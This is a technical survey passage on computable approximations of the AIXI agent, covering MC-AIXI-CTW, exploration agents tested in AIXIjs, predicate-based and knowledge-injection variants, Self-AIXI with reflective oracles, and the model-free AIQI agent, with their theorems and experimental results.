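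The comparison looks reasonably fair. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it separately for each domain. They also checked that their version of Active-LZ reproduced the published results. But the learning curves measure experience and leave out computing time. U-Tree and Active-LZ choose an action by looking up stored estimates, while MC-AIXI-CTW runs a new search each time, which took more than ten seconds per action in the two Tiger domains.

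### Pac-Man with limited sight

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent moves through a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts, but it observes only 16 bits at each step. These indicate walls next to it (4 bits), ghosts in direct line of sight (4 bits), food in direct line of sight (4 bits), the smell of food within a distance of 2, 3 or 4 (3 bits), and whether a power pill is active (1 bit). The reward takes up another 8 bits. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for running into a wall, and 50 for getting caught by a ghost. It gains 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

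The agent used trees of depth 96 and a horizon of 4 cycles, with 500 simulations per action while it learned. Its average reward rose with experience over about 250,000 cycles, and with the number of simulations, which ranged from 500 to 5,000 in the tests. In the plots by Veness and colleagues, average reward in the tests stays below 2 per cycle. The best possible score is unknown, so nobody can say how far the agent is from optimal.

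Veness and colleagues watched the agent play and concluded that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable in the arcade game. The paper's list of rewards includes nothing for eating a ghost, so it is unclear how much reward the agent lost by not chasing them. Its behaviour also became erratic in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. The short horizon is a likely reason. If no food lies within four moves, almost every simulated future consists of the same small penalties, and the agent chooses between them largely by chance.

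Veness and colleagues name the restricted class of models as one of the agent's two main limits. The agent will do poorly in any environment that a suffix tree of bounded depth can't predict well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if the tree has to be large. They considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Trees can become large because a suffix tree must split on the 19 most recent bits before it can use the bit 20 places back, even if those 19 are irrelevant. If all 20 bits vary freely, the agent has to learn more than a million contexts separately.

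The other limit is exploration. Planning with the full mixture would in principle determine when the agent should explore, but the computation is intractable unless the horizon is very short. The agent therefore relied on random actions, which were good enough for the eight small domains. Other researchers had already developed exploration methods with proven guarantees for problems with a manageable set of states. Veness and colleagues left open whether similar methods exist for Bayesian agents that treat the whole history as the state.

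## Later agents built on the MC-AIXI design

Researchers who built on MC-AIXI-CTW kept its combination of a Bayesian mixture and a tree search and changed one part at a time. Some changed how the agent explores, and others changed which models go into the mixture. Veness and colleagues had named exploration and the choice of models as the agent's two limits.

### Why an optimal learner can stop exploring

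A Bayesian agent like AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.6 in every cycle, and the agent knows this. A button either works and gives 1 in every cycle, or never gives anything, so one press reveals which. With 100 cycles left, the agent presses the button only if it thinks the probability that the button works is above about 1.5%. Below that, it pulls the lever, learns nothing about the button, and faces the same choice in the next cycle with less time to benefit from a press, so it never presses the button even if it works. An agent that looks only six cycles ahead needs a probability above 20%.

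The agent's decision is still correct on average if its starting weights, or prior, are the right ones to average with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An agent with a bad prior may never collect the data that would correct it, whereas a predictor receives such data just by watching a sequence.

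There are many universal priors, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. The choice hardly matters for prediction, since changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such bound holds for AIXI, so a bad choice of prior can seriously harm its performance.

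The main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment gets a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the usual mixture gets the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 99% against 1%. As long as the agent follows the policy, both make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, just under 1% of the maximum. The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum from doing so. The prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

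Such an agent can do worse than chance. If it earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, it will stick to that policy, although coin flips would get half right. It is vulnerable because it looks ahead. An agent with a horizon of one cycle ignores the threat and predicts well.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs grow only slightly when translated between the chosen machine and an ordinary one does not help much, because with $\varepsilon=0.01$, ordinary programs become at most 7 bits longer on the dogmatic machine. Translation in the other direction also adds little length if the dogma is simple.

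In the same paper, Leike and Hutter also prove that an older result in AIXI's favour holds for every policy, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. The result is that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. It holds for any policy because, wherever a rival first acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

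*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the usual remedy of adding an exploration method, such as Thompson sampling (described below). Another such method is BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. It switches to pure information-gathering whenever its expected information gain is high enough, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal. BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap, where the best possible value is low and easy to reach.

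### Testing the explorers in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran the first experiments on these variants of AIXI. Their program runs in a web browser, and Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), gives more of the results. It includes these agents:

- The Bayes agent plans with the whole mixture, as AIXI does.
- Thompson sampling picks one candidate environment at random, according to the current weights, and acts as if it were true for a whole planning horizon. Then it picks again.
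- The minimum description length (MDL) agent acts on the simplest candidate that the history has not ruled out.
- Three knowledge-seeking agents ignore the reward. The Kullback-Leibler agent values percepts that reduce its uncertainty about which candidate is true. The Square and Shannon agents value percepts that the mixture considered improbable.
- BayesExp combines the Bayes agent with bursts of Kullback-Leibler exploration. The published experiments contain no scores for it.

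The main test was a 10-by-10 maze with one reward dispenser. The agent sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. Standing on the dispenser gives 100 points with 75% probability, but the tile looks like any other. All agents used ρUCT to plan six cycles ahead, with 600 simulations per action. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

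They replaced context trees with two models made for mazes. In the location model, the agent knows the layout and has 100 candidates, one for each possible position of the dispenser. The first reward eliminates all but one. In the tile model, the agent doesn't know the layout or the number of dispensers, and it keeps separate counts for every tile. After $n$ visits without a reward, the probability it assigns to a tile being empty is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so it never becomes certain that the tile is empty.

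The thesis gives the share of reachable tiles that the knowledge-seeking agents had visited after 200 cycles (mean and standard deviation):

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77% ± 21 | 99% ± 1 |
| Square | 66% ± 27 | 87% ± 8 |
| Shannon | 66% ± 30 | 73% ± 10 |

The Kullback-Leibler agent did best because it seeks percepts it can learn from, whereas the Square and Shannon agents seek improbable ones. Those two would keep watching flips of a coin they already knew to be fair, though they would learn nothing from it. When Aslanides put a source of random percepts next to the starting tile, they stayed to watch it, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored normally. With the location model, even the Kullback-Leibler agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, and it wanders at random from then on.

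Thompson sampling did poorly despite its theoretical guarantee. In 50 runs it never found the dispenser before cycle 50. The agent walks to a tile and waits there for the rest of the horizon, although four cycles without a reward are enough to rule the tile out with more than 99% confidence. If the dispenser in the sampled environment is more than six steps away, the planner's search doesn't reach it. A longer horizon would let the search reach more distant tiles, but the agent would also wait longer at each wrong one. Planning in one environment takes much less computation than planning in a mixture of 100, however, and the gap to the Bayes agent narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten cycles.

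The MDL agent failed completely in the noisy maze. It started with the hypothesis that the dispenser was in the first corner and stayed there for the whole run, because no number of missed rewards can rule out a dispenser that gives a reward only 75% of the time. When the dispenser always gave a reward, the MDL agent beat the Bayes agent because the order in which it considered hypotheses led it to search near the start first.

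Aslanides also gave the Bayes agent a dogmatic prior. The maze had no traps, but under this prior the neighbouring tiles were probably traps that would lose the agent 5 points per cycle forever. It lost only 1 point per cycle by waiting, so it stayed in its corner until the end.

Two results remain unclear. The paper reports that the Bayes agent earned significantly more reward with the tile model than with the location model, while the thesis reports that it earned considerably less. Both report that it explored more with the tile model. With the location model, the Square and Shannon agents earned more reward than the Bayes agent, because the dispenser was the only source of noise and they stayed on it. Aslanides found this perplexing, suspected a bug or a quirk of the planner, and left the question open. The result may not contradict the theory, because the Bayes agent is optimal on average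 over all positions of the dispenser, and every run used the same maze with the dispenser in the same corner.

The planner was a bottleneck throughout. It took well over 99% of the agent's computing time, and even an agent given the true maze fell short of the best possible score. ρUCT does not track the agent's position, so it wastes simulations on plans such as left, right, left, right.

### Logical features instead of raw bits

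MC-AIXI-CTW predicts from the most recent bits, in order. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the bits with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the infection rate rose in the last cycle. The paper's agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, treats the list of answers as the current state. Its trees split on these answers, and a generalised form of CTW still computes the exact mixture over all the trees.

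Using predicates in the tree removes some of the old restrictions. In a betting game called Jackpot, bets usually win on cycles whose number is a multiple of certain integers and usually lose otherwise. A suffix tree of bounded depth can't represent that rule, for the same reason that it can't represent a reward on every prime-numbered cycle. A tree that tests predicates can represent the rule if it has suitable ones, such as "the cycle number is a multiple of 7".

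The agent first reduces a large set of predicates to a smaller one. For each possible reward, the selection method marks the situations in which that reward is unusually likely and discards predicates that do not affect the marking. The result depends on the order of the predicates, so the main experiments repeated this process on 500 random sets of eight and kept the predicates that survived most often. The agent then plans with ρUCT. Because the remaining state space is small, the agent can keep its search results throughout its lifetime and needs far fewer simulations per step.

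Yang-Zhao and colleagues first tested their agent on four small domains: Jackpot, biased rock-paper-scissors, a taxi problem on a 2-by-5 grid and a game about stopping bank robberies. Given the same predicates to choose from, the agent matched or beat U-Tree and the newer PARSS-DT, which also build states by splitting.

The larger test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links, taken from email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity. That makes $12^{1133}$ possible states, or more than $10^{1222}$, compared with about $10^{60}$ in Pac-Man. The agent sees only test results, and many people go untested. It has 11 actions: do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the network, or quarantine for one step some share of the best-connected people, meaning those who lie on many of the shortest paths between others.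 The agent loses 1 point per person quarantined, 0.5 per person vaccinated, and further points for every positive test. It earns 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

The selection method kept between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 predicates. When positive tests carried a large penalty and vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With stronger vaccines, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain times. U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve. The experiments included no comparison with a neural network or a fixed rule such as permanent quarantine, so it is hard to judge how good the agent's policies are.

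The most informative comparison changed only the features and kept the same learner and planner. When a standard method, random forests, picked 30 predicates from the same set, the agent's reward did not rise, and its behaviour showed no clear pattern. Even with the better selection of predicates, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already reached the highest immunity, because no combination of the available predicates captured that fact. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expected better domain knowledge in the original set to fix this.

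### Adding models during the run

More data can't add the right model to a mixture that lacks it. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore presents DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent to which a person can supply new models while it runs. Each model in the agent is itself a generalised CTW mixture over its own set of predicates.

When DynamicHedgeAIXI adds a model that has made no predictions yet, it weights the model as if it had predicted past rewards as well as the whole mixture did. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gave the rewards so far a probability of 0.03 and the other 0.01. The mixture gave them the average, 0.02, so the new model enters with a weight of 0.02 alongside the others' 0.03 and 0.01, which is a third of the new total. From then on, Bayes' rule updates the weights as usual, based on how well each model predicts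 rewards.

To choose an action, the agent runs a separate tree search with each model and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. This is a significant departure from AIXI because each search treats its own model as the true one, and so assigns no value to finding out which model is right. The agent relies on random actions to explore, and at first takes them in more than 99% of cycles.

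Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the total squared error of the agent's value estimates is at most

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log|\bar M|,$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, $|\bar M|$ the number of models ever supplied and $k$ the number of times the true model changes. The theorem assumes that the truth is always one of the supplied models. If nobody supplies a good one, the guarantee is empty.

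In the experiments, a program rather than a person played the expert, drawing predicates from a useful pool and a useless one. The share from the useful pool started at 5% and rose in steps of 5 percentage points. The agent held ten models at a time. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the model with the lowest weight with a new one already trained on the previous 4,000 steps. It used 20 to 50 simulations per step, compared with at least 250 for MC-AIXI-CTW.

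In the taxi and epidemic domains, DynamicHedgeAIXI's reward stayed flat until useful models were added, then rose far above that of U-Tree and PARSS-DT. The agent learned more slowly, especially in the taxi domain, in a version where each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced. U-Tree was steadier in biased rock-paper-scissors. That game needs only two predicates, which U-Tree found quickly and DynamicHedgeAIXI found eventually.

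### Where the gains came from

The later agents improved mainly because people built more knowledge into them. Aslanides wrote models that already included the concepts of a tile, a wall and a dispenser. He concluded that such models take a long time to build and don't carry over to new environments, while CTW learns too slowly to be useful. For the epidemic task, people wrote the functions behind the predicates and supplied the contact network. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DynamicHedgeAIXI places a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert, and suggest generating predicates semi-automatically.

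MC-AIXI-CTW also depended on human design choices, such as including the smell of food in Pac-Man's observations, so the contrast with it is one of degree. Selecting features automatically was also an improvement. Between 2012 and 2014, Veness, Marc Bellemare and others used general methods to extend the mixture to larger classes of models. But none of the experiments with features or supplied models shows an agent discovering a good representation from raw percepts, which AIXI's mixture over all programs would do by definition.

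Progress on this design seems to have slowed. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) still call an agent from this line the best direct approximation of AIXI, and they use it in a theory of how to charge agents for the harm they do to others. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no implemented agent that combines a mixture with tree search and clearly goes beyond the domains above. The newest related agent to be implemented, by Kim and Lee, doesn't use a model of the environment.

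## Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions instead of planning

Most of the agents described so far choose an action by searching through possible futures, and they start the search from scratch each cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that does not search. It learns to predict its own future actions, much as it learns to predict its percepts, and judges each available action by the reward it would get if it then behaved as predicted.

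### Two mixtures and one choice

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second Bayesian mixture, $\zeta$ (zeta), over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\pi$ ranges over the candidate policies, and $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the current weight of $\pi$. Bayes' rule updates these weights after every action, just as it updates the weights in $\xi$ after every percept.

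The agent then computes a value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ for each action $a$. This is the expected discounted reward in $\xi$ if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\zeta$ from then on. It takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Self-AIXI's formula maximizes only over the current action, whereas AIXI's also maximizes over the action at every future cycle. Self-AIXI instead averages over the percepts and the agent's own later actions. Computing this average exactly would require going through exponentially many futures, but sampling gives a good estimate. If the discounted total lies between 0 and 1, then 10,000 simulated futures give a standard error of at most 0.005, however far ahead they run. AIXI's nested maxima can't be estimated this way, which is why MC-AIXI-CTW needs a search tree.

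### How one step can come to equal a plan

Suppose each round of a game has two cycles, and the agent goes left or right in each. Going left first gives 5 points, and then going right adds 2. Going right first gives nothing, but going right again gives 10. Going left in the second cycle never gives any points. A planner compares the best totals, 7 and 10, and goes right first.

Suppose Self-AIXI is given these rules and counts only the rewards of the current round. Its self-model predicts its action in the second cycle with a KT estimator, the formula that context trees use to predict a bit from earlier counts. If $p$ is the predicted probability of going right in the second cycle, going left first is worth $5+2p$ and going right first is worth $10p$.

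| Round | Predicted probability $p$ | Value of left first | Value of right first | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | left |
| 2 | 3/4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | right |
| 3 | 5/6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | right |
| 10 | 19/20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | right |
| Full planning | – | 7 | 10 | right |

In round 1 the agent goes left. Its decision in the second cycle is the last one, so it needs no self-prediction and takes the 2 points. The self-model records that the agent went right. This changes the first action in round 2, and the values then approach those of full planning. In a longer task, the agent can learn good actions in the same way, first for the last decision and then for earlier ones.

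The self-model predicts actions that the agent chose by maximising a value, so it must learn to anticipate the agent's improvements. Catt and colleagues point out that a mixture over all computable policies can represent this process. The agent then uses prediction to do the work of planning, and they suggest that in practice strong sequence predictors such as language models could make these predictions.

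### The likeness to AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, partly work this way. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves, and a tree search starting from these proposals usually finds better ones. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves chosen by the search, a process called distillation, so the next search starts from better proposals. MuZero does the same but learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules.

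In Self-AIXI, the mixture $\zeta$ corresponds to the network and Bayesian updating to training, while a single maximisation over the next action replaces the tree search. AlphaZero and MuZero improve on their networks' proposals by looking many moves ahead, so they rely less on an accurate self-model. However, they have no proof of optimality in general environments, and Catt and colleagues wanted to provide one for the underlying idea.

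### The theorems and their assumptions

The main theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI by the environment mixture's own estimate of value. Let $V^*_\xi$ be the value of acting optimally in $\xi$, as AIXI does, and $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ the value of acting like Self-AIXI. For every true environment $\mu$ among the candidates,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\bigr]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

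where $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$ and the expectation is over histories that Self-AIXI itself produces.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is in $\xi$, and it makes two further assumptions about the agent. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the candidates in $\zeta$, and it must be what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". This means that the policy's expected shortfall after the worst next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times its expected shortfall after the agent's own choice, where the shortfall is the best possible value minus the policy's value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor per cycle. With a discount of 1% per cycle, the worst action can increase the expected shortfall by only about 1% compared with the agent's own choice.

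The proof has three steps:

1. Since the agent's own policy is in $\zeta$, the self-model's predictions converge to what the agent really does.
2. The agent's choice then improves less and less on the behaviour that $\zeta$ already predicts, so the expected gain from changing a single action goes to zero.
3. A policy that no single change can improve is optimal, provided this also holds after actions the agent does not normally take. The off-policy condition is there to cover those actions.

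Another theorem shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward in the true environment also approaches AIXI's. This requires the further condition that $\xi$ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI's history.

Catt and colleagues also prove a self-optimising theorem. If some sequence of policies approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, then Self-AIXI does too. AIXI has the same property, but Self-AIXI also needs the assumption that the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts is already almost as good in $\xi$ as those policies. Catt and colleagues had not found an interesting pair of environment and policy classes that meets all the conditions.

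### When the agent does not trust itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that Catt and colleagues give no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. If the agent assigns too much probability to choosing to sink, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would swim.

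The agent can fail in the same way in the left-right game, even when the mixture contains its true policy. Suppose $\zeta$ contains two policies with equal starting weights. One is the agent's actual policy, which always goes left first and then right. The other flips a coin for its first move, then goes right after left and left after right. To evaluate going right first, the agent updates the weights as if it had made that move. Its actual policy never goes right first, so all the weight shifts to the other policy, which goes left next and earns nothing. The agent therefore values going right first at 0 and going left first at 7. It goes left first in every round and never gets the 10 points, even though its self-model soon predicts its actions almost perfectly.

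Neither example looks very exotic, although Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition fails only for exotic classes. Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem, in which an agent nearly certain of the environment and of its own policy acts almost optimally. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

An agent that plans several steps ahead avoids the problem by assuming it will carry out its plan, but that assumption can be false. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

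### Grain of truth and reflective oracles

AIXI's mixture only has to contain the true environment, because AIXI chooses its actions and never predicts them. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, so its policy mixture $\zeta$ needs a grain of truth, meaning it must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. The class of all computable policies does not provide this. Self-AIXI's actions depend on two mixtures over infinitely many programs, and there is no general argument that the resulting policy is computable. Adding that policy to the class changes $\zeta$, which changes the values of the actions and possibly the policy itself, so the class may still lack the agent's policy. The class has to be a fixed point, which means it already contains the policy of the agent it defines.

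Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the same problem in 1993 for players who predict each other in repeated games. They gave a small example of a solution in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each candidate strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best reply is also one of them. But this solution covers only one known game, and several later theorems ruled out broad families of larger solutions.

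Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle in this sense is an imaginary device that a program can query while it runs. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $T$ outputs $\alpha$ on input $x$ greater than $p$?", and $T$ may itself query the same oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. (For programs that may run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.)

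The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output A with probability above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs A with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

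A program can use the oracle to estimate any such probability by repeated halving. The first query tests whether the probability is above 1/2, the second tests whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Twenty queries determine the probability to within about one millionth. Policies that use the oracle can therefore predict other policies that use it, including themselves, without an endless regress of simulations.

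Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of such policies that includes every computable policy, a mixture $\zeta$ over the class, and a Self-AIXI policy based on $\zeta$. This Self-AIXI policy may have to randomise when two actions are equally good. One version of the theorem requires an environment mixture that a program can compute to any chosen precision. In another, the environments use the same oracle as the policies. Wyeth and colleagues also correct an equation by Catt and colleagues that did not update the policy weights on the action under consideration. They do not change the off-policy condition, and they note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

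Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge to their answers. This gives Self-AIXI a consistent definition and, with a suitable environment class, a limit-computable version, but not a usable algorithm. For several agents, the construction requires that they all share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players. They consider the construction more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself.

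### Adding random exploration

Kim and Lee remove the off-policy condition by changing the agent. With a small probability $\tau$, it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows Self-AIXI's rule. Each of the $|\mathcal A|$ actions therefore has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$ in every cycle, and any sequence of $L$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^L$. If the agent were persistently wrong about what follows such a sequence, this would add a fixed amount to its overall prediction error. Since this error goes to zero, the agent's predictions must become accurate even for deviations from its usual behaviour. On Wyeth's island, the agent would eventually jump into the water by chance and learn that it can swim.

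The proof covers these deviations for $L$ cycles and omits later rewards, which discounting reduces to at most $\gamma^L$ of the total. On a scale where the best conceivable value is 1, the eventual shortfall is at most about $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 1% per cycle ($\gamma = 0.99$) and one random action in 10,000 cycles ($\tau = 0.0001$), the bound is 0.02.

The guarantee holds with probability 1 in every environment among the candidates. AIXI has no such guarantee. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can keep its eventual shortfall below 1/4 in all computable environments. But an agent can satisfy this guarantee, like BayesExp's, even if an exploratory action ruins its future. The proof also gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. If the agent has two actions to choose from and acts randomly in one cycle out of 10,000, the lower bound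 on the probability of a particular 10-step deviation is about $10^{-43}$.

Kim and Lee still assume a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. Together, the two repairs give a version of Self-AIXI with a complete optimality proof, but no real computer can compute either of its universal mixtures.

### Agents that may meet their own copies

Self-AIXI updates its policy weights only on actions and its environment weights only on percepts. If another player in the environment runs the same program, the agent's own behaviour contains information about that player, but Self-AIXI does not use it directly because the weights are separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore replaces the policy and environment mixtures with a single mixture $\rho$ over "universes", which are rules that give the probability of both the agent's next action and its next percept. With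 only one set of weights, an action can change what the agent expects of its environment.

The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. If the agent instead believes that the other will make the same move as it does with probability $q$, cooperating yields an expected $3q$ points and defecting $5-4q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies $q$ is 1, so cooperating yields 3 points and defecting yields 1.

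This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory recommends defection because it counts only what an action causes, and one copy's move does not cause the other's. Philosophers have long disagreed about which theory is right, and the mathematics of joint prediction does not settle the question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current predictive models estimate the conditional probabilities it uses.

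An agent with a universal prior favours universes with similar agents from the start, because they have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000. The paper proves that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. If the agents' mixtures have a grain of truth, the agents learn to predict each other correctly, and each ends up close to a best response given its beliefs about how similar the others are.

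To obtain that grain of truth, the paper extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes. It also proves that an alternative exists, the "reflective universal inductor", which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query. Both constructions are theoretical, and no computer can run the resulting agents.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study what happens without them. Their joint AIXI applies the ordinary universal mixture to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. The agent's own behaviour then lies outside its hypotheses, and for some uncomputable sequences of actions it fails to learn to predict its percepts. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions, and it has not been implemented.

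Wyeth's own variant, self-reflective AIXI, is also purely theoretical. It adds a reflective oracle to the joint mixture and, like Self-AIXI, chooses one action at a time. Wyeth shows that with the oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn from experience whether its actions and its environment are connected. The constant can be very large, so the choice between joint and separate mixtures may still matter a great deal early on.

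### The version that ran

Catt and colleagues ran a program based on self-prediction, MC-Self-AIXI-CTW, but it kept the tree search. It differs from MC-AIXI-CTW only in drawing the later actions in its simulations from a second context-tree predictor, trained on its own past actions, instead of choosing them at random. Veness and colleagues had tried much the same thing in a preliminary experiment and found that it helped.

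Both versions played five of the earlier domains for 10,000 cycles, with 500 simulations per action. The table gives the average reward over the last 2,000 cycles, next to the nearly optimal scores Veness and colleagues reported using the resources listed earlier.

| Domain | Random playouts | Self-predicted playouts | Veness and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
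| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (rewards shifted by 2) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the first three domains, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. The Kuhn poker scores include an offset that keeps encoded rewards from being negative. Without it, both versions' scores would be slightly negative, so both were still losing.

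The evidence is thin because each result comes from a single run. The baseline in the cheese maze also looks too weak. It scored −1.0 after 10,000 cycles, which is what a mouse gets for wandering without finding the cheese, while Veness and colleagues came close to the best score with only 2,500 cycles and the same 500 simulations. The exploration schedule allowed only about 200 random actions per run, which may have been too few. Both versions searched, so the experiment shows that a self-model can improve a tree search, but not how well an agent would do with the self-model alone.

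## AIQI: predicting returns without a world model

Self-AIXI needs a model of the environment to estimate where its future actions lead, even though it does not search over them. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), works without such a model. It directly predicts the return of each available action, which is the total discounted reward that will follow it. Q is the usual symbol for an action's expected return. Kim and Lee released their paper in February 2026 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that August.

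A model-based agent chooses its actions by predicting percepts, while a model-free agent learns from experience how good each action is, without predicting what the world will do. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, but all earlier agents with a proof of optimality in general environments were model-based, including AIXI and Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee mention one earlier model-free method with a related aim, Optimal Direct Policy Search (2011), which tries out computable policies one after another. It needs tasks that restart after a limited number of cycles, whereas AIQI learns from a single uninterrupted interaction with its environment.

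### Inserting returns into the history

AIQI counts the rewards of $H$ cycles, starting with the current one:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is the discount factor per cycle, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1 too. The agent then rounds the return down to a multiple of $1/M$. With $M=10$, a return of 0.37 becomes 0.3. This leaves only $M$ possible returns, so a Bayesian mixture can predict them like any other symbols in a sequence.

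The return of an action includes rewards from the next $H-1$ cycles, so the agent does not yet know its most recent returns when it chooses an action. AIQI therefore inserts a return into the history only at every $N$-th cycle, counting back from the current one, where $N$ is at least $H$. This way, the agent has already seen every reward included in the inserted returns.

Take $H=N=2$ and, to keep the numbers simple, let the return be the plain sum of two rewards. After five cycles, the record might look like this:

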